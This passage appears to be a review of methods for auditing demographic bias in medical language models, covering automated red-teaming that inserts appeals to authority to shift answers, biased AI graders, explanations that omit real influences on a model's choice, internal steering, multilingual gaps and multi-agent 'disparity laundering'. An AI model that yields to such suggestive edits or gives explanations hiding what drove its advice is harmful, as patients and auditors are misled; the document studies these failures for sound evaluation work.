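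Part of this gap may come from the labels. An answer that repeats "American Indian or Alaska Native" has more long words than one that repeats "White", so it scores as harder to read even if the advice is identical. Deleting the labels before scoring would test this. The formulas also give the average message for each sex an implausibly high reading level, above grade 22, possibly because they treat a bulleted list as one long sentence.

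### Automated attackers and graders

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) automated red-teaming of 15 models. Their bias test used 415 clinical scenarios. Each model answered the original scenario, then an AI agent read the answer and chose the edit to the scenario most likely to change that answer.

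| What the agent changed | Share of answers that shifted |
|---|---|
| Added a sentence that invites a reasoning error, such as an appeal to authority | 81.1% |
| The patient's emotional tone | 24.1% |
| The patient's identity or circumstances | 24.0% |
| The patient's dialect, politeness or language | 23.9% |

The study's headline bias figure of 81% therefore mainly shows that models are suggestible and has little to do with social context. The 24% figure for identity does not estimate how often ordinary patients would get different advice, because physicians had kept the scenarios most likely to expose bias and the agent then picked the label. The test also treats a model's first answer as the unbiased reference, so it may count chance variation and warranted changes as bias. Red-teaming is better for finding cases to test under controlled conditions than for estimating rates.

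Testing on this scale usually needs automated graders too. In other parts of the study, GPT-4o checked whether answers leaked private information, and GPT-4o and o3 together checked for factual errors, although both models were also being audited. The privacy grader agreed almost perfectly with clinicians, while the error detector was right in 82% of its test cases.

A grader can agree closely with clinicians and still be unfair. Suppose a model gives unsafe advice to 30 of 500 housed patients and 60 of 500 homeless patients. A grader with the same bias accepts a lower standard of care for homeless patients, so it catches 27 of the 30 unsafe answers in the first group but only 27 of the 60 in the second. If it makes no other mistakes, it agrees with clinicians on 96% of the answers. Yet it puts the rate of unsafe advice at 5.4% for both groups, when the actual rates are 6% for housed patients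 and 12% for homeless patients.

Clinicians should therefore check a grader's accuracy separately for each group. An auditor can also change only the patient's label, keep the answer the same, and see whether the grade changes. When the right advice doesn't depend on the patient's circumstances, it is simpler to hide them from the grader.

### The reasons a model gives

An auditor might look for bias simply by asking a model to explain its advice. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) tested how much such explanations leave out, varying the identity of doctors rather than patients. They asked GPT-4o mini and six small open models to choose one of five invented family doctors and give a reason in a sentence or two. They randomised each doctor's rating, fee, reviews and other details independently, and used names to suggest gender and ethnicity.

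Because the details varied independently, the average difference in how often the models chose doctors with and without a feature estimates that feature's effect. Raising the fee from $90 to $190 lowered a doctor's chance of selection by 20 percentage points, or 0.2 points per dollar. Dividing another feature's effect in percentage points by 0.2 gives the equivalent discount in dollars.

| Difference between doctors | Change in chance of selection (points) | Equivalent discount |
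|---|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7, not 3.9 | +31.4 | $157 |
| South Asian name, not White | +2.9 | $14 |
| Hispanic name, not White | +2.8 | $14 |
| Female name, not male | +2.5 | $12.50 |
| Black name, not White | +1.3 | $7 |
| East Asian name, not White | +0.3 (not significant) | $1 |

Depending on the model, 57% to 91% of the stated reasons mentioned the rating. At most 0.03% mentioned gender, and at most 0.03% mentioned ethnicity. Even a perfectly honest model would seldom mention either, because their effects are small. But a 2.5-point advantage means that about 53% of the chosen doctors had female names instead of 50%, so gender would have tipped roughly 3 choices in 100, yet it appeared in at most 3 of every 10,000 reasons.

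It is less certain that gender and ethnicity caused the tilt. Gillani and Baig had planned to check whether different names from the same group did equally well, and the names did not, so some of the advantage may come from particular names. That problem doesn't affect the result for list order. The doctor listed last was 6.2 percentage points less likely to be selected than the doctor listed first, and the models rarely mentioned order either.

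The models also gave the fee far more weight when the patient was uninsured, which is warranted, and 42% to 56% of the reasons mentioned price. A model's explanations can therefore be accurate about the main influences on a choice and still omit a smaller one that an auditor cares about.

A model's explanation is useful evidence when it cites a patient's identity, as GPT-4o's did for most of the mental-health referrals that Omar and colleagues challenged. Identity may still have affected a recommendation if the explanation doesn't mention it, so an auditor has to change that detail and measure the result. A clinician who reads one recommendation with its reason has no way to do that.

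### Looking inside the model

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a patient's race or sex from these activations. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of gendered language, notes that this doesn't establish which layers affect the output.

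To find out, researchers change the activations and watch what happens. In activation patching, they copy activations from one prompt into another. In steering, they push the activations in a direction associated with a group:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here *h* is the original list of numbers, *v* is the direction, and α is the strength of the push. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a study of credit decisions, uses steering to look for bias in a model whose decisions are equal across groups. If pushing one group's cases toward another group flips many more decisions than the reverse push, the model doesn't treat the two groups the same way.

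Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, used activation patching on OLMo 7B, a small open model. Only 6% of the multiple sclerosis patients the model invented were men. This rose to 100% when the researchers copied in activations from the sentence "The patient is Male" at a single layer, at double strength. Race was harder to change and involved several layers.

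They then used patching to assign a sex or race to hospital summaries of patients with anxiety. The share of patients OLMo judged to be at risk of depression was 3.5 percentage points higher when the patch made them female than when it made them male. The gap between Black and White patients was 8.25 points. Stating the patient's sex or race in the prompt instead gave gaps of 3.6 and 4.3 points, respectively. The close match for sex suggests that the patch worked much like a written label. The race result varied widely with the wording of the question, and the doubled patch strength is arbitrary, so the size of the race gap doesn't show what a real patient would experience. In a separate test with one case for each comparison, patching sex moved the correct diagnosis by an average of 0.24 places in the model's ranked list, and patching race moved it by 0.08.

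A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders on two Gemma 2 models. The feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to "African American" but also to mentions of cocaine, incarceration and gunshot wounds, an association that counting decisions alone could not have shown.

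Strengthening the feature raised the share of patients whom the models judged likely to become belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. Ahsan and Wallace chose the strength partly because it produced many "yes" answers, so these figures show the effect of a very strong intervention rather than of mentioning race in a note. None of the models' written reasons mentioned race, but the prompt asked for reasons after the yes or no, so they justified an answer the model had already given.

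Switching off race-related features inside the models reduced bias in a simple task but had little effect in more realistic ones. When the researchers switched off the "Black" feature, the share of Black patients among invented cocaine-abuse cases fell from 88% to 46%, compared with 64% after a written instruction to avoid stereotypes. But when models did more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from hospital notes, switching off all seven to nine race-related features changed their preference for yes over no by less than 3%. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the racial gap in four of five tasks and overcorrected in the other. In realistic notes, race may be so mixed up with clinical information that no small set of features contains it.

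In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) also found information about race spread across many parts of three models. They asked each model to guess a patient's race from clinical sentences that mentioned only a language or country. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Reversing and amplifying a few neurons (single units in the network) corrected about 80% of its errors. There were only three possible answers and the edit suppressed the wrong one, which makes the result less impressive. They did not test whether the edit would change a diagnosis or treatment.

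The largest effect on diagnoses comes from a method that reads the model's activations without changing them. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. Changing one gender word altered between 9.7% and 53.5% of the answers, depending on the disease. The summary stayed the same, so its pronouns may sometimes have contradicted the stated gender, which could have contributed to the changed answers.

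At each layer, the method measures how much the model favours "yes" over "no". If an early preference grows stronger by the last layer, the method raises that answer's score. If an early preference for "yes" fails to grow, it pushes toward "no". If the early and late layers favour different answers, it does nothing. The method corrected 17.7% of wrong answers and made 1.3% of right ones wrong. Gender was irrelevant to the questions, but changing that one word still changed 38.0% of hypertension answers, down from 53.5%, and 21.5% of diabetes answers, down from 35.1%.

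Edits to a model's internals need controls, just as edits to a note do. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) reports the effects of random edits alongside those of every deliberate edit, because almost any large disturbance can change an answer. It also cites evidence that sparse autoencoders can find different features when researchers retrain them on the same data, and that steering works unreliably across inputs. Social bias may be especially hard to detect. *CogBias* (2026) found that probes detected it less accurately than they did other biases, such as errors of judgment.

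These methods also require access to a model's activations, which companies seldom give to outsiders. The clinical experiments that changed a model's decisions all used open models with 9 billion parameters (learned numbers) or fewer. A hospital that buys a commercial tool would have to rely on the developer to run such tests, and could check the results only by changing the notes and comparing what the tool writes.

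## Testing across populations, languages and overlapping identities

Most of the audits described so far varied a patient's race or sex, used American categories and presented cases in English. A model could pass all of them and still give poor advice to a deaf patient or to someone asking in Zulu. No auditor can test everyone, so the failures an audit can find depend largely on whom it includes.

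### Choosing whom to include

PROGRESS-Plus is a checklist of social factors linked to unfair differences in health. The letters in PROGRESS stand for place of residence, race (with ethnicity, culture and language), occupation, gender and sex, religion, education, socioeconomic status, and social capital (roughly, the people a patient can rely on). "Plus" covers other sources of disadvantage, such as age, disability and sexual orientation.

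For *Applying an equity lens to interventions* (2013), O'Neill, Tabish and colleagues asked experts to support each of the eight letters with an example of an unfair difference in disease and an intervention that could reduce it, and found examples for all of them. Researchers first used the list in reviews of medical studies. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for testing triage software. The table applies the list to the man with flank pain.

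| Factor | What audits usually vary | A detail that an audit could add |
|---|---|---|
| Place of residence | Seldom anything | Lives two hours from a hospital |
| Race, ethnicity, culture, language | Four to six American race categories | Needs a Somali interpreter |
| Occupation | Seldom anything | Loses pay for every missed shift |
| Gender and sex | Man or woman | Is intersex or nonbinary |
| Religion | Seldom anything | Is fasting for Ramadan |
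| Education | Seldom anything | Has trouble reading |
| Socioeconomic status | Sometimes income or insurance | Can't afford the prescription |
| Social capital | Seldom anything | Has nobody to drive him home |
| Plus | Sometimes age | Is deaf |

Several of these details justify different advice. For example, a man with nobody to drive him home shouldn't leave alone after a dose of morphine.

Of the 24 studies that Omar and colleagues reviewed, 16 examined gender and 11 examined race or ethnicity, but only two examined each of age, socioeconomic status and language. None of the 24 came from Africa, South Asia or Latin America. Ahmed and Sadka, in *Auditing Demographic Bias in Mistral*, varied only gender, race and age, one at a time, and found differences in accuracy of less than 4 percentage points. Their audit couldn't reliably detect differences that small, so its null result is weak evidence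 of equal accuracy, even for the groups it covered.

The worst harm may come from mentioning patient details other than race and sex. The triage test by Jarrett and colleagues found no consistent harm from mentioning race, but Young and Matthews note that mentions of homelessness, age and substance use led to harmful changes.

Broad categories can also hide differences within a group. Kondrup and Imouza acknowledge that the US Census categories they used are too coarse for a detailed study of overlapping identities. "Asian", for example, covers both a newly arrived refugee from Myanmar and a third-generation Japanese American lawyer.

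Auditors can rarely test every factor on the checklist. *Equity and specific populations* (Welch, Petkovic and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviews of medical evidence, advises reviewers to choose factors from the perspective of the people who should benefit. It adds that a factor can bring more or less disadvantage depending on the time and place. For an auditor, this means starting with the patients who will use the tool. For example, a clinic that sees many Somali families should test the tool in Somali before it adds a fifth race category.

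### An audit built for China

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, varied five attributes that matter in Chinese health care: sex, ethnicity (Han or minority), education, income and health insurance. Each attribute had two values, so every case had 32 versions. Three older Chinese models, from the Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan families, each answered every version of 19 cases 25 times, for 45,600 responses in total.

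Insurance had the clearest effect on treatment plans. The models referred uninsured patients to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often than insured ones, and the difference was significant in 16 of the 19 cases. Most of this effect came from Qwen. The models also referred minority patients 1.1 points more often than Han patients, and low-income patients 0.8 points more often than high-income ones. Changing the patient's details moved the leading diagnosis up or down the models' lists in 11 cases, but no group consistently did worse.

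Liu and colleagues interpret the extra referrals as a possible refusal to treat, reflecting the financial pressures on Chinese hospitals. That is plausible, but they did not assess which referrals were sensible, and a referral could also help an uninsured patient if the other hospital is cheaper.

The choice of categories also matters. In the national data that Liu and colleagues use, only 0.5% of patients with hypertension had no insurance, so the audit's clearest effect may apply to very few people. Varying the type of insurance might reveal differences that affect many more people. "Minority" is also a broad label in China, which officially recognises 55 minority groups.

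### Accuracy and safety in other languages

A model may also interpret or answer a patient's messages less well when they are in another language. *HealMed* (2026) tested this with 1,000 medical questions in nine languages, after two bilingual medical experts checked every translation. Fourteen models answered the questions that had fixed answers, and ten of them also wrote free-text answers, which a language model graded from 1 to 5.

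| Language | Average loss of accuracy compared with English (points) | Written answers graded below 3 |
|---|---|---|
| English | – | 10.3% |
| German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese | 2.1 to 6.5 | 17.4% |
| Thai | 5.9 | 22.8% |
| Swahili | 15.4 | 47.2% |
| Zulu | 28.9 | 59.7% |

Accuracy gaps between languages varied widely from model to model. The five proprietary models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, were only 1.9 to 5.5 points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six languages. Two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B, had almost the same overall accuracy (about 65%), but the gap was 9.7 points for Gemma and 26.8 for Qwen. Three models built for medicine had gaps of 13.6 to 20.8 points, so medical training did not prevent them. Part of the drop in the written grades could come from the grader, which may be weaker in Zulu.

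Training data probably explain much of the gap. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports that training small models on medical material in 20 languages raised their performance by nearly 40% on average, and more than tripled it in the best low-resource result. (A low-resource language is one with little digital text to learn from.)

Translation errors can also distort the test. The experts in *HealMed* rated the original machine translations above 4.7 out of 5 on average. Yet correcting them changed measured accuracy by an average of 5.8 points in Zulu and 4.9 in Thai, up for some sets of questions and down for others. An auditor who uses unchecked machine translations can't tell whether a low score is due to the model or the translation.

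All the questions in *HealMed* were first written in English, so they test how well a model handles a language more than how well it handles a local health system. They can't show whether a model has accurate information about which drugs a rural South African clinic stocks or how far away the nearest scanner is. Welch and colleagues recommend checking whether such differences would change how well an intervention works in low- and middle-income countries. To do this, auditors would need to write cases with local clinicians as well as translate existing ones.

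Recent models still have safety gaps between languages. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries*, a study of questions about a bone disease of the hip, found that ChatGPT-5.6-Sol's advice was less usable in Chinese than in English and more often left out minor safety information. Claude-Fable-5 also left out such information more often in Chinese.

The kind of mistake can change with the language too. In *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong*, the English answers tended to suggest services that didn't fit the local system, while those in Traditional Chinese recommended unproven additional therapies. Accuracy scores could be equal in both languages despite this difference.

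*Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, which compared Polish and English cases, suggests a possible remedy for models that do much better in English: translating the patient's message into English first. According to the paper, this step can introduce translation errors, delays and privacy risks. Some of the models tested showed little difference between the two languages.

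None of this shows whether a model's *social* biases change with the language. A preliminary check in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* found that patterns of bias were highly correlated between English and Chinese prompts. This suggests that similar groups are at a disadvantage in both languages, but the gaps could still be larger in one.

### Patients who need an interpreter

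Audits usually represent patients with limited English with a line in an English note, such as "needs an interpreter". That line needs careful wording. In an early design by Bellibatlu and colleagues, the limited-English description differed from the others in form as well as in the patient's language. Their current design states the patient's language in every description and uses the same number of words in each.

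Even a well-written label doesn't test the words that the patient receives. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) tested translations of 34 real sets of instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital. Professional translators graded 148 sections without knowing whether a person or Microsoft's translation software had translated each one. The table shows the share of sections with an error that could affect care.

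| Language | Software | Professional translator |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

One error turned a warning to expect changes in sensation after surgery into a warning to expect changes in poetry. The software was a dedicated translation system, so these figures don't show how a current language model would do. A small pilot, *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, found Claude Sonnet's Spanish clinically acceptable, with one case flagged for regional vocabulary. But the Seattle software also did well in Spanish, so this result is weak evidence about translation into Somali.

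Without machine translation, patients often get no translation at all. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* cites a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received instructions in that language. This strengthens the case for using the software for Spanish. But the Somali translations, which had a potentially harmful error in nearly every section, could be worse than instructions in English.

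Automated checks can miss translation errors. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) raises the possibility that a translation into a low-resource language scores well because it left some words in English. When software translates the text back into English to compare it with the original, those words match perfectly, even though the patient may not understand them.

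### Testing overlapping identities

Testing race and sex separately can miss a problem that affects only one combination, such as uninsured Black women. Lee and colleagues gave each of 190 real emergency patients 12 identities, combining two sexes with six races, and asked seven models for a triage level. The largest gap they highlight came from GPT-4o mini, whose average levels included these:

| | Men | Women |
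|---|---|---|
| White | 3.05 | 2.75 |
| Native Hawaiian | 2.55 | 2.38 |

A lower number is more urgent, so the model rated Native Hawaiian women 0.66 of a level more urgent than White men. Changing White to Native Hawaiian among men lowers the level by 0.49, and changing man to woman among White patients lowers it by 0.29. Together, these changes add up to 0.79 before rounding, which is more than the actual gap. The combination therefore adds nothing extra here, although Lee and colleagues describe bias as most pronounced at particular intersections.

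The gap still affects the patients concerned. But an auditor testing whether a *combination* of identities matters has to compare two differences, and the extra noise roughly doubles the number of cases needed to find an effect of the same size. Lee and colleagues also write that White men were the least preferred group across all models, but their published averages show this for only three of the seven models, including one tie.

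The number of groups grows quickly. Four races, two sexes, three insurance types and two languages make 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 groups, and so 47 comparisons with a single reference group. Solving the formula for the minimum detectable difference for the number of independent cases gives

$$n = \frac{(z + 0.84)^2\,(\psi - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the difference to detect, ψ is the share of pairs in which the decisions differ, and *z* is the threshold for significance. For an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference when 20% of pairs disagree, *z* is 1.96 and *n* is about 620.

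That covers one comparison. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 47 comparisons needs a *p*-value of about 0.001 or less. This raises *z* to 3.27 and *n* to about 1,340. The number of cases only about doubles because each case can appear in all 48 versions, but running every version once now takes 64,320 prompts. Writing 1,340 different cases and having clinicians review them would probably be harder than running the prompts.

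The simplest way to reduce the number of cases needed is to name a few comparisons in advance. An audit with five comparisons instead of 47 needs about 920 cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues, for example, specify two intersectional groups instead of testing every combination. The choice of groups should be based on evidence or patients' concerns, since the audit will provide little information about the groups it leaves out.

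An auditor can also estimate overall effects first. Each case in the 48-group design contains 24 pairs that differ only in sex, and averaging them removes much of the random variation. If sex had the same effect in every case and version, about 26 cases would be enough to detect a 5-point difference. Effects vary between cases, so the audit would need more than that, but it could still need far fewer than 620.

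A pooled model estimates all the groups together. For each group, it starts with the gap that the separate effects of race, sex, insurance and language predict, then moves part of the way toward the gap in that group's own data:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{predicted} + w\,(\text{observed} - \text{predicted}), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

Here τ is how far groups' gaps typically fall from their predicted values, and SE is the standard error of the group's observed gap. Suppose the predicted gap for uninsured Black women who speak Spanish is 2 points, the observed gap is 8, τ is 3 and SE is 4. Then *w* is 9/25, or 0.36, and the estimate is about 4.2 points. Pooling makes false alarms less likely, but it would also shrink the estimate of a real 8-point gap, so the auditor should report the observed gap too.

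The auditor could also screen all 48 groups with a modest number of cases, then retest the groups with the largest gaps. The retest needs new cases because those gaps are partly due to chance.

### Labels and real patients

A model may give the same advice whatever group label a note contains and still serve real members of some groups less well. Suppose a model ignores age and is correct for 90% of patients with textbook symptoms and 70% of those with unusual ones. If 20% of younger patients and 50% of older patients have unusual symptoms, the model will be correct for 86% of the younger group and 80% of the older. Changing only the age in a note would not reveal this gap, because the model's answer would stay the same.

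Tests with simulated patients can show only how a model responds to patients' labels. The person or model that writes the case decides how an elderly Somali woman describes chest pain, what her record leaves out, and which illness she has. If those choices are wrong, the test does not measure how the model performs for real patients in her group.

Having a language model play the patient doesn't solve this. *Implicit bias in digital health* (Gao, Feng and Jahng, 2025) reports systematic biases in how four models represent the health attitudes of different countries and social groups. *MIRA* (2026), an audit of health answers in English and Chinese, states that its controlled prompts do not simulate how patients naturally write.

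Testing on real conversations avoids some of these problems. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* used untranslated recordings of conversations in a Korean emergency department. The models often under-triaged patients when nobody had said aloud why another clinic had referred them, which a vignette would normally include.

Evidence from real patients is scarce outside hospitals. Alamoudi and colleagues describe a review of 22 studies of AI triage, none of which used real patient data from primary care. They propose measuring how often the tool correctly identifies patients who need urgent care in each group, and investigating any gap between groups of more than 5 percentage points.

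In a made-up example from Alamoudi and colleagues, the share of urgent patients the tool correctly identifies falls from 90% for White patients in the least deprived areas to 69% for minority patients in the most deprived. With 200 urgent patients in the first group and 80 in the second, a gap of more than 5 points would appear by chance about 3 times in 10 even if the tool correctly identified 85% of both groups. The researchers therefore recommend reporting confidence intervals and treating most intersectional results as exploratory.

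Larger samples are hard to get because real patients, unlike vignettes, belong to only one group each. Detecting a fall from 85% to 80% takes about 900 urgent patients in each group. If a group makes up 1% of visits and one visit in five is urgent, finding 900 such patients takes about 450,000 visits, more than the entire Boston dataset used in many of the triage audits. Most hospitals would have to pool records with other hospitals to study such a group.

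### What affected communities can contribute

Patients know things about their care that a researcher may not think to test. A deaf patient could point out that advice to "call if it gets worse" is useless without a number to text, which suggests both a test case and a patient attribute to include. Speakers of a language can say which regional words they use. Kondrup and Imouza plan focus groups with intersex, nonbinary and ethnic-minority participants, but only after the audit. Involving them earlier could change what the audit measures.

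Communities can also help choose which outcomes an audit measures. Welch and colleagues note that travel, out-of-pocket costs and stigma may matter most to patients even though studies seldom report them, and an audit that measured only triage levels would miss all three. In the earlier ratings of written answers, members of the public reported more bias than physicians or equity specialists did, so professionals can't simply stand in for them.

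Margins are harder to set because they involve both values and statistics. Martos and colleagues chose theirs, 0.2 on a five-point scale, with the hospital's language-services staff. Patients might ask for a stricter margin, but that would require more cases. Reducing the difference that an audit must detect from 5 points to 2.5 raises the number needed from 620 to about 2,500.

A few volunteers can't speak for everyone who shares a label, and people with the least time and money are the hardest to recruit. Paying participants, providing interpreters and recruiting through several local organisations would help. Another obstacle, Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, is that patients with Medicaid or limited English are concentrated in the hospitals and clinics least able to afford repeated model runs.

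## Tests of teams of models, finished products and people using them

Most audits send a prompt to one model and read its answer, but patients rarely deal with a model on its own. A hospital tool may have several models exchange answers before it suggests a triage level. A company may add its own instructions and warnings to a chatbot, and speech software may transcribe a visit before a model processes it. A nurse, doctor or patient then decides what to do with the advice. Any of these steps can add or remove a disparity, so some researchers now test whole systems and the people who use them.

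### Teams that share a bias

Some clinical tools use several copies of a model, called agents, which assess a case separately, read one another's answers and settle on a joint decision. Developers hope the group will correct its members' mistakes. This works when the mistakes are independent. If five agents each get a random 20% of cases wrong, the majority is wrong in only about 6%. Voting doesn't correct a bias that all five share.

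Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested what such teams do with racial bias. They took 120 real emergency cases from the Beth Israel Deaconess records and wrote each one in five versions, which described the patient as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or gave no race. Every other word stayed the same. Each team consisted of five copies of one open model and reached its decision in four stages:

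1. Each agent gave an ESI level on its own, along with decisions on laboratory tests, imaging, admission, pain relief and mental-health referral.
2. Each agent read some of its colleagues' decisions and revised its own.
3. The agents exchanged and revised their decisions once more.
4. A final call to the model, in the role of the senior physician, read the case and the five revised answers and issued the team's decision.

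The researchers varied which of the other four agents each agent could read. In the shared pool, each agent read all four. In the ring, each read its two neighbours, and in the chain, each read only the agent before it. In the hub, one central agent read the other four, and those four read only the central agent.

Before any discussion, changing the patient from White to Black altered between 6.2% and 10.6% of triage levels, depending on the model. Most of these changes made the level more urgent for the Black patient (99 more urgent and 11 less urgent for Llama, 63 and 26 for Phi-4). After discussion, the teams' final levels were still more urgent for Black patients in all 20 combinations of model and pattern, by an average of 0.019 to 0.069 of an ESI level. If every change is by one level, a gap of 0.069 means that changing the label from White to Black made the level more urgent for a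 net 7 in 100 patients.

The table shows the average gap over the four patterns, in ESI levels. The last three columns give the team's decision after an attempted fix.

| Model | First answers | Team decision | Fairness instruction at the last step | Race removed at the last step | Every agent told to correct its bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.038 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.061 |
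| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.053 | 0.042 | 0.065 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.046 | 0.074 |
| Phi-4 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.078 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.053 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.076 |

Over all 20 combinations, the gap averaged 0.044 of a level both before and after the discussion. Wang and colleagues also report that every model has at least one communication pattern that amplifies its bias, but the evidence for this is weak. Mistral's gap in first answers ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four patterns. That spread must be chance, because the agents had not yet read anything from one another, and it is wider than any difference between patterns in the final decisions.

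Wang and colleagues present their figures as descriptive estimates, without significance tests, and rely on the gap's consistent direction. They ran each combination three times. The gap favoured Black patients in 57 of the 60 runs and was exactly zero in the other three. This is good evidence of a tendency to favour Black patients in these cases, though all 60 runs used the same 120 patients.

The racial gap is small compared with the teams' ordinary errors. In the 60 cases checked against the hospital's recorded triage level, the teams were off by 0.7 to 1.0 of a level on average, more than ten times the gap. The models tended to rate cases as less urgent than the hospital had, so rating Black patients as more urgent brought most models' answers for them slightly closer to the record and, on that measure, put White patients at a disadvantage.

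### Why late corrections failed

Two of the attempted fixes applied only to the last step. In one, Wang and colleagues told the model in the senior physician's role to decide strictly on the clinical presentation. In the other, they gave it the version of the case that didn't mention race. Neither fix changed the gap in any combination by more than about 0.02.

By then, the urgency levels already reflected the bias. In one case, three of the five agents rated the version with a Black patient one level more urgent than the version with a White patient. The other two gave both versions the same level but switched to the majority's answer after the first exchange. The last step therefore received five identical, plausible levels, with no mention of race to remove or ignore. Anyone who read only the Black patient's record would have found nothing wrong with it. Wang and colleagues call this disparity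 laundering.

When the researchers had two of the models explain every answer, the team's level differed between the Black and White versions in 62 of 720 pairs of runs. None of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race, so reading them would not have revealed any influence of race.

Warning every agent about stereotypes from the start made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations. The gap already favoured Black patients, so the models may have overcorrected, but the experiment doesn't show why the gap grew.

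The researchers then gave each of the five agents a different version of the same patient and gave the last step the version without race. In the shared pool, the agents that saw the Black and White versions ended up with a gap between them that was 67% to 94% smaller than the gap in the ordinary teams' decisions. In the ring, it was 33% to 100% smaller. In the chain, where most agents never read most of the others, a gap remained in two models and grew in three.

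These percentages measure disagreement between two members of a team, not a difference in patients' care. The second difference disappears by design because every patient goes through the same five versions, whatever their race. Giving all the agents the version without race from the beginning also removes it, and Wang and colleagues found that this simpler method was about as accurate. So removing demographic words failed only because it was done too late. Either method would still need exceptions for details that matter clinically, such as a patient's sex before a CT scan.

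Another possible remedy is to mix different models in one team. The researchers tested one such team, with an agent from each of the five families. Its gap was 0.017 of a level, the smallest of any team, and its triage levels were among the most accurate. But the gap still favoured Black patients in all three runs, and one team is too few to show that mixing models helps.

Wang and colleagues also looked for bias by sex, using only Qwen3. In the hub pattern, the agents' imaging decisions shifted between the sexes in ten cases during the first exchange, always toward men. The team's final decisions did not differ by sex. Wang and colleagues treat the early shift as a bias that an audit would miss, but patients would have received the same care.

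Their practical advice to run each version of a patient through the entire team and compare the final decisions is still sound. This is expensive, because five agents answering three times each, plus the last step, make 16 calls to the model for each version of each case.

### ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that answers health questions and suggests how urgently to see a clinician. Researchers at Mount Sinai began testing it two days later and published the results in *Nature Medicine* as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026).

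The study used 30 scenarios, each with and without findings such as laboratory results, which made 60 vignettes. Each vignette had 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier to care (insurance, transport or work), and whether family or friends played down the symptoms. For each of the 960 prompts, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four lettered options, ranging from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Three physicians had set the correct level for each vignette, and they accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the half that were borderline.

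The table gives the results from the study's supplement. The first two columns of figures cover vignettes whose single correct answer was care within 48 hours. The last two show how often the recommended level shifted in borderline vignettes.

| Detail | Under-triaged without it | Under-triaged with it | Shifted without it | Shifted with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family or friends play down the symptoms | 17.9% | 13.4% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
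| Barrier to care | 17.0% | 14.3% | 7.1% | 9.6% |
| Patient is Black | 14.3% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| Patient is a woman | 14.3% | 17.0% | 7.5% | 9.2% |

After correction for eight tests, the only significant effect was that of a relative's reassurance in borderline cases, which raised the number of shifts from 8 to 32 out of 240 (odds ratio 11.7, 95% interval 3.7 to 36.6). According to the article's summary, most shifts were toward less urgent care, but only 21 of the 40 were. Thirty of the 32 shifts after reassurance stayed within the range that the physicians accepted, and in the clear cases under-triage was slightly less common with the comment than without it. Reassurance therefore made the advice less stable, but there is little sign that it made the advice dangerous.

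The results for race are much less certain. The data are compatible with anything from 8 fewer to 14 more under-triaged Black patients per 100. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also write that the product showed resistance to the demographic biases of general-purpose models, a conclusion their data can't support. In one vignette, a diabetic emergency with laboratory results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 4 of 8 Black patients and 1 of 8 White patients. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 28% of the time, so it doesn't establish a racial difference, but it shows how few errors the comparison is based on.

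The prompts stated race only for Black patients, so the test compared people labelled Black with people whose race was not given. It had no control for the effect of adding a label. The researchers also ran each prompt only once, so they could not measure how much the answers varied when the same prompt was repeated.

A triage letter is a poor measure of how a model responds to barriers to care. Someone with chest pain and no car needs care as urgently as anyone else with chest pain, but also needs advice on how to get to the hospital. A single letter can't show whether ChatGPT Health gave that advice.

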